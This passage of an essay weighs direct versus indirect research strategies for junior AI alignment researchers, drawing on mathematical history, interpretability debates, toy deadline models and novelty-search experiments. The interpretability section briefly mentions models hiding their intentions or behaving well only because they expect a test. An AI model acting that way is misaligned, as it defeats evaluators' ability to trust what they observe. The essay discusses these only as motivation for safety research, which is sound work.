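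It is hard to test whether a researcher who works on a simpler problem is avoiding the hard one. On Wentworth's account, someone who follows Hilbert's advice to solve a simpler problem first could give the same explanation as someone who flinches from the hard problem. The difference would have to show up later, in whether the simpler problem led to progress on the hard one.

Wentworth's advice had also changed since 2022, when he told the typical new researcher to tackle the hard parts. He now thought the typical recruit could not. Many recruits had come through university clubs of the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to choose careers by how much good they do, and most were ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He estimated that seeing a way to make progress on the hard parts takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, though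 not the degree, which he lacks himself. He had tried training people and found no substitute for years of study. He proposed recruiting physicists and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

So Alice was right to stop, and the advice to attack the hard part applies to people who already have some way to make progress on it. This is close to Hamming's condition. It is also closer than it first appears to Tao's advice to mathematics students, because both require years of learning other things first. Wentworth, however, would have people do that learning in physics or a similarly technical subject before they enter the field. As tsvibt points out, recruits would still have no list of problems to start from.

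One commenter objected that progress on a hard problem often does not look like tackling it. Another compared alignment to P versus NP. Complexity theorists trying to settle that question work on problems that might help, such as algebraic complexity, the study of how many additions and multiplications a formula requires. Similarly, the commenter and many others had thought about solving alignment directly, realised that they were not ready to write down a solution, and turned to questions that they hoped would address the hard part without solving it completely.

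The central question of algebraic complexity, VP versus VNP, is in effect whether some formulas that are easy to write down are much harder to compute than others. In December 2026 Quanta Magazine reported proofs of the long-standing conjecture that they are. P versus NP was still open, and specialists disagreed about how much closer this indirect route had brought them to solving it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had written in November, after a run of AI results in the field, that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. His colleague Lance Fortnow saw no good approach and did not expect a proof in his lifetime.

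When readers scored Wentworth's essay about a year after it appeared, one gave it −4 points. The reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to what is tractable, and cited a comment by Leo Gao of OpenAI that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Another reviewer gave it +4 and praised the account of flinching, but did not score it higher because Wentworth reasons backwards from a single problem. This reviewer believed that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that it is somewhat counterproductive to define the field by one big problem when it could aim at deep scientific understanding. Garrabrant and Demski had taken the same position seven years earlier, with more emphasis on AI risk as the ultimate reason.

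### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In 2022 Soares supported it but thought that its practitioners were aiming at modest, reachable targets when they needed to understand minds well enough to reshape them. In 2025 some of the field's leading researchers decided that this more ambitious target was a mistake.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal activity down into many separate features that people can recognise. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a linear probe in a practical test, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a much simpler method that looks for a single direction in the network's activity. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders,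 and in December it announced a general change of strategy from reverse-engineering networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability.

A pragmatic project starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions. The researchers then choose a stand-in task they can measure now, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda and his colleagues were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and thought researchers could too easily mistake an elegant account of a network for a true or useful one. They meant the measurable task to prevent this mistake.

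Gao replied within days, defending the ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work. He compared it to using a proper debugger on a faulty program instead of printing out a few values at a time. A model that behaves well because it is honest may look the same from outside as one that behaves well because it expects a test, and fully understanding the mechanism would let researchers tell them apart. He also argued that future systems will differ from today's, and that people who better understand why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

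In November 2025 he and his colleagues at OpenAI had trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation in computer code, they could isolate the part of the network responsible, and it was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality. But these models were far less capable than commercial ones, and they had yet to extend the method to those.

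Both sides claimed to be working on the hard part. The pragmatists thought a direct attack meant staying close to the dangers people want to prevent, and they saw general understanding as a detour that had not yet produced useful results. Gao saw the measurable tasks as the detour, because success on present models may not carry over to later ones. The pragmatic team had better evidence about which methods were useful in 2025, but the two sides mainly disagreed about which would be useful for later systems, and the evidence could not show that.

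### Leaving the hard part to AI

Wentworth's first example of avoidance in 2022 was the plan to have a future AI do the hard parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith viewed the idea more favourably in 2025. He was fairly optimistic that AI systems could automate alignment research whose results people can test by experiment, at least once they had automated other sciences. He was less sure about research that resembles philosophy or forecasting, where people are bad at judging results. His distinction depends on how well people can check the work, not on how creative it is. Relativity, for example, was an enormous conceptual breakthrough that physicists could test.

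The mathematical proofs of 2026 strengthen the case for delegation where results can be checked. Lean could check Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis because people had stated the hypothesis exactly long before anyone could prove it. Alignment has no agreed, exact statement. Parts of it may become precise enough to delegate, and Christiano's method of listing concrete difficulties is one way to find them. Wentworth's objection applies to the rest, since he thinks most of the difficulty lies in finding the right statement.

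## Does the historical record support the advice?

Both sides of the dispute about alignment could cite the historical cases. The best argument against attacking a problem head-on is that the tools needed to solve it may come from unrelated work. Much of what settled Fermat's Last Theorem and the last Weil conjecture came from people working on something else, and so did CRISPR. Nobody could have said beforehand which tools would matter, and long direct work had produced only partial results. A beginner who insists on working on the problem itself will therefore probably waste years.

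The claim about tools is true of these cases but not of all. Lagrange, Abel and Galois made their tools to study equations, and Hamilton probably had Poincaré's conjecture in mind when he began work on the Ricci flow. The claim about foresight is partly right. Rankin could not have known in 1939 that squaring coefficients would help with conjectures nobody had yet stated, but Serre and Grothendieck knew what kind of cohomology they needed before anyone had built it. The conclusion about beginners is the weakest step because of selection bias, as calculated earlier. Far more people work on other things than on any famous problem, so a large share of the tools can come from elsewhere even if each person there has a tiny chance of supplying one.

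The best argument for directness is that the people who solved these problems were trying to solve them. Abel, Deligne, Wiles, Perelman, Alpöge and the AlphaFold team were all working on the problem itself, or on a statement they knew would settle it, and all devised a last step for it. Others had similar tools but no such aim, and did not combine them. After Ribet's theorem, for example, many specialists in elliptic curves were at least as well placed as Wiles to prove modularity, but most thought it hopeless.

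The people who solved these problems were aiming at them, but this is weak evidence that aiming helps, since hardly anyone proves a famous conjecture by accident. The people who had the tools and did not use them are better evidence. Aiming at a problem does not guarantee success, though. If Ye is right about the August 2026 result on the zeta function, specialists who were trying to raise the record overlooked a combination of two known ideas for up to 26 years.

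The argument also has little bearing on beginners. Wiles turned to modularity in 1986, after more than a decade of other work, and Deligne had learned two subjects before he combined them. Abel and Galois are the exceptions. Abel had left school only a few years before he settled the general quintic, and Galois was still a student, but they had much less earlier work to master than Wiles did. The cases therefore support keeping a central problem as one's aim, but give little support to working on it directly from the start. They fit Wentworth's 2022 advice to newcomers less well than his 2024 view that the typical recruit is not ready for the hard parts.

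*Focus on the Hardest Part First* argues for directness without relying on biography. If a research plan needs solutions to A, B and C, and nobody can solve C, all the work on A and B is wasted. Suppose, for illustration, that A and B each have a 90% chance of success, C has a 10% chance, and each takes a year to settle. The plan succeeds 8.1% of the time in any order. But starting with C takes 1.2 years per plan on average, while leaving it until last takes 2.7, so someone who starts with C can test more than twice as many plans in the same time.

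The argument assumes that one can work on C before solving A and B. Hamilton could not have done so, because one of the hardest parts of his programme was ruling out collapse, a problem he could not have stated before he had the Ricci flow and knew how it behaved in easier cases.

### What alignment lacks

Fermat, Riemann and Poincaré left questions that can each be stated in a sentence, whereas alignment researchers do not agree on what would count as a solution. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, calls his own definition "somewhat deviant" because it does not require AI systems to be aligned in one of the usual senses. He also distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, by never building superintelligent agents, and from handling it without getting the main benefits of superintelligence.

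Someone who attacks a vague problem directly can spend years on the wrong version of it. Poincaré also began with the wrong version, but he had stated his first test exactly enough to find a counterexample four years later. Vagueness also hinders indirect work, because a reduction needs two exact statements. Ribet could prove that modularity implies Fermat's theorem, but nobody can prove that understanding a network's features implies alignment. A vague target also makes useful tools harder to notice. Alpöge recognised the useful method in a redundant theorem because he knew what he wanted to prove.

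A vague problem statement probably harms indirect work more than direct work. Someone working directly on the problem can at least try to clarify the statement, which is itself progress, while someone working indirectly depends on others to do it. But an exact statement is not always necessary, because a good test can largely replace it. Biologists never had a formal definition of gene editing, yet they saw within months that Cas9 was a great advance, because they could check whether it cut DNA where they wanted.

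Mathematicians can also check a solution, and their mistakes do little harm. The flaw in Lamé's proof was found in less than three months, and the gap in Wiles's proof was found before publication. A flawed method of aligning AI may pass every available test and fail only in a system powerful enough to do serious damage. This makes direct attacks more dangerous, because people are most likely to rely on a false solution that looks complete.

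The difficulty with indirect work is knowing whether a result carries over to the central problem. No one took Weil's theorem on curves as a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis, because the step from one to the other was clearly missing. When a safety method works on a small language model, it is less clear whether it will work on more powerful ones. Doctors also work without proofs, but they can try a drug on a few patients before giving it to millions. Alignment researchers disagree about whether they will be able to run the equivalent of a small trial, because the systems that worry them most may behave differently from any they can safely test.

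The other difference is that many alignment researchers expect to have much less time. The last Weil conjecture took 24 years from its statement to its proof, and about as long passed between the discovery of CRISPR repeats and the first human cells edited with CRISPR. *AGI safety career advice* warns that even a PhD is long compared with the time that may be left.

### Working to a deadline

A small model with illustrative rates shows how much a deadline matters. Suppose a direct attack succeeds at a constant rate of 1% a year. An indirect route has two stages that researchers must complete in order, such as building a theory and then applying it, each with a rate of 5% a year. The chance of success within t years is 1 − e^(−0.01t) for the direct attack and 1 − (1 + 0.05t)e^(−0.05t) for the indirect route.

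| Years available | Direct attack | Indirect route, both stages to do | Indirect route, first stage already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 39% |
| 50 | 39% | 71% | 92% |

The indirect route takes 40 years on average and the direct attack 100, but the direct attack is the better choice for anyone with less than about 11 years, because the indirect route requires two successes. Once someone has completed the first stage, the indirect route is far better at every deadline in the table.

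These results depend heavily on the assumed rates. If the direct attack has only a 0.2% chance of success each year, the indirect route overtakes it in less than two years. The rates can also change a great deal over time, as they did for protein structure. And the model counts only detours that lead to the problem, although many lead nowhere and a researcher cannot tell in advance which ones will.

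Uncertainty about the deadline helps the indirect route. Suppose the deadline is ten years away on average and, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year. The direct attack then succeeds before the deadline 9.1% of the time and the indirect route 11.1%, because the slower method gains more from the chance of having several decades. Someone who says "about ten years" should therefore not plan as if it were exactly ten.

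People may also be able to postpone the deadline, which matters particularly to anyone whose research plan takes a long, indirect approach. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith argues that making time for alignment research is as necessary as doing it, and that restraint in building more capable systems remains extremely important. tsvibt goes further, and doesn't especially think his readers should attack the core technical problem, because he considers it more important to stop research towards more capable AI and thinks increasing human intelligence would be a better investment.

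### Searching without a goal

The model assumes that researchers can tell when they are making progress. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied what happens when the obvious measure of progress is misleading. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes altered copies of candidate solutions, keeps those that score well, and repeats. Their candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense the nearest walls and the direction of the goal, which it had to reach within a fixed time.

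One version of the algorithm scored each network by how close to the goal its robot finished. The other, called novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each network by how far its robot finished from the nearest places where other robots had ended up. Lehman and Stanley kept everything else the same and allowed up to 250,000 attempts in each run. As a control, they ran a version with random scores.

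| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 18,274 attempts on average | Solved in 40 of 40 runs, after 56,334 attempts on average | Solved in 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and the only way through leads away from it at first. When robots were scored on distance to the goal, those stuck in a dead end outscored those that had started along the right path, so the algorithm kept the wrong ones. Novelty search did not favour the dead ends, and once it had explored them, only new places scored well. It also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its robots covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for those scored on distance, although a robot that fell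 over in a new way could score as well as one that walked.

Novelty search still depends partly on the goal. Lehman and Stanley had to check every robot against the goal to know when to stop, and alignment researchers may have no such check. Another weakness is that a robot in the open maze could always reach a new place by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for a goal.

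Later work explains when novelty search fails. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) point out that someone has to decide which behaviours count as different, which requires knowing which features of behaviour matter, though not how they matter. In the maze, comparing robots by their finishing position worked well. When Lehman and Stanley instead treated all robots that finished equally far from the goal as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. According to *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), novelty search can also do badly when the range of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task.

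*Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) repeated the maze experiments and found the same pattern, with a smaller advantage for novelty search. Novelty search solved three increasingly difficult mazes in 50, 23 and 14 of 50 runs, while scoring by closeness to the goal solved them in 50, 0 and 0.

Researchers in the field have mostly responded by combining novelty with something else. One remedy gives candidates credit for novelty only if they meet a minimum standard. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) adds a search for the goal and a person who picks out promising candidates. Newer methods, such as the one in *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025), look for solutions that are both varied and good by making each candidate compete mainly with similar ones.

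The robots that chased the goal were following a measurement of progress, so they most resemble alignment researchers who work on whatever improves a score on present models, not those who attack the hard part. Wentworth complains about this kind of work. Someone working on the hard part may have to go years without visible progress, like a robot on the right path through the hard maze. The experiment is therefore evidence against trusting a poor measure of progress, but not much evidence against having a goal.

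Sometimes the obvious measure is a good one. Entrants in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structure, worked to raise a score and eventually solved most of the problem. The robot experiments also relied on an algorithm that could discard hundreds of thousands of failures, whereas a researcher may have time for only a dozen serious projects.

### One junior and a whole field

Advice that is right for each junior researcher can be wrong for the field. Suppose, again for illustration, that exactly one of two approaches can work, and that the evidence makes the more popular one 60% likely to be right. Each researcher on the right approach has a 2% chance of solving the problem. Each researcher therefore has a better chance on the popular approach, 1.2% against 0.8%. But if a hundred researchers all choose it, the field has a 52% chance of a solution, compared with 64% if forty of them choose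 the other approach.

*My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment* makes this distinction, and derives its advice to newcomers from a list of ways a growing field could fail. Soares's 2022 complaint was also about the field, that too few people were working on the central problem. His argument does not imply that any particular newcomer should join them.

Differences in taste lead researchers in a field to try a range of approaches without anyone planning it, but taste is a less reliable guide for one person. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* suggests that researchers build their own model of the threat and compare it with what each approach assumes. Several approaches may remain after this comparison, and choosing between them by personal fit is risky because a researcher may end up working on something irrelevant.

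Sophie Germain's unfashionable work on Fermat's Last Theorem helped the field but never gave her the proof. Anyone who encourages junior researchers to take similar risks for the good of the field should tell them that their work may help the field without giving them the result they want, and should be ready to support them if it fails. A funder or a mentor with many students can withstand a failed project more easily than a junior researcher who needs results to get the next job.

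### What cheap AI labour changes

AI systems speed up some kinds of research much more than others. According to *Large Discovery Models* (2026), extra computation helps most when reliable, repeatable feedback can direct the search. Scientific discovery is harder partly because the right idea may be one that the current model doesn't represent and can't reach.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI research agents with fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of altered inputs. Most runs find no bug, but a fuzzer records which parts of the software each input reached and concentrates on inputs that reached new ones. He, Wang and colleagues think that research agents need a similar, easily obtained signal, such as whether an experiment has ruled out an explanation, and a separate final test that the agent cannot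 tune its work to pass.

To test the idea, He and colleagues used simulated worlds with hidden physical laws. An agent that kept track of what it had learned found a hidden law, while agents that only tried to fit their existing data did not. The proposal is a middle way between the two kinds of robot in the maze. But they limit it to search within a declared problem, so it does not cover deciding that the problem was wrongly stated, which may be what alignment most needs.

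In the deadline model, if AI makes the second stage of the indirect route ten times faster and leaves the first stage unchanged, the chance of success rises from 2.6% to 14% within five years and from 9% to 33% within ten. Even if AI progress also halves the time available from ten years to five, the chance still rises from 9% to 14%. These gains depend on the first stage ending in something that people can check. Otherwise, AI will mostly produce more results that nobody can judge.

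AI systems also reduce the work needed for direct attempts. Sumner's request for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a few sentences and led to a new theorem that Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct". Alpöge and Claude later succeeded with more guidance. A junior mathematician can now ask an AI system to try the central problem directly for a few days before spending years on an indirect approach. In alignment, the same request would produce an essay, and someone would have to work out whether it was right.

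A machine-checked proof might not be enough either. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can still be confident that it is true, because they understand the statement. A proof that an AI system is safe would be only as good as its definition of safety, and people who did not understand the proof would find it harder to notice what the definition had left out.

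Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, observe that AI can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour. They propose that universities judge people more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work, and less by papers alone. If alignment organisations did the same, junior researchers would have less reason to collect easy results, an incentive that Wentworth partly blames for the state of the field. But judging people by discussion would favour those who can describe a hard problem well, whether or not they can make progress on it.

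### What a mentor could tell a junior

*AGI safety career advice* recommends that people with little research experience look first for the best possible mentor, who may well work outside alignment. Such a mentor does not have to choose between the two slogans.

A junior should keep the original aim in mind, perhaps by writing down which part of alignment the work is meant to help with and what result would show that it does not, then rereading the note every few months. Wiles and Alpöge both held on to a problem for years before they could work on it. Mojica is a counterexample. He had no application in mind when he studied repeats in a salt-loving microbe, and he might well have stopped if he had insisted on one. So a junior who finds the side question more interesting than alignment can reasonably pursue it for its own sake, but should stop describing it as alignment research.

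Another piece of advice is to learn tools widely. Deligne needed both modular forms and Grothendieck's theory, and had learned the first out of general interest. Stepanov is the counterexample, because he proved Weil's bound for a large class of curves without the theory Weil had built for it. Breadth also takes time that a junior researcher with a ten-year horizon may not have. It makes sense to begin with subjects that several approaches use, such as probability, linear algebra and the practical training of networks. Since AI systems can now supply much of the technical detail, knowing what a tool can do may matter more than being fluent in it. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was largely of this kind.

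The hardest advice to give is when to turn to the problem itself. A good time is when someone proves that the problem reduces to one in a subject the junior researcher knows, or solves a simpler analogue by a method that might carry over. Ribet's theorem was such a reduction for Wiles. In the deadline model, the first stage is then complete, and the chance of success within five years is 22% instead of 2.6%.

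An indirect attack can fail even when a problem has been reduced to other conjectures or when related cases have been solved. Grothendieck's standard conjectures would have implied the last Weil conjecture, but nobody could prove them in time to use them. Topologists had solved Poincaré's problem in every dimension above four by the 1960s, but their methods did not work in dimension three. A mentor should therefore also ask, as Wiles did, whether partial results would be worth having if the main attempt failed.

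Waiting for a sign that a problem has become approachable can also be a mistake. No reduction turned protein structure prediction into an easier problem, and a biologist who had waited for one would have missed the whole effort. The field had a clear task and a public test, which let people learn from decades of poor results. If a junior alignment researcher can describe a concrete difficulty, in Christiano's sense, and a test that would show whether a method overcomes it, there is little reason to wait. If nobody can yet describe the difficulty that precisely, spending a few months trying to do so is a direct attack short enough for even a beginner to try.
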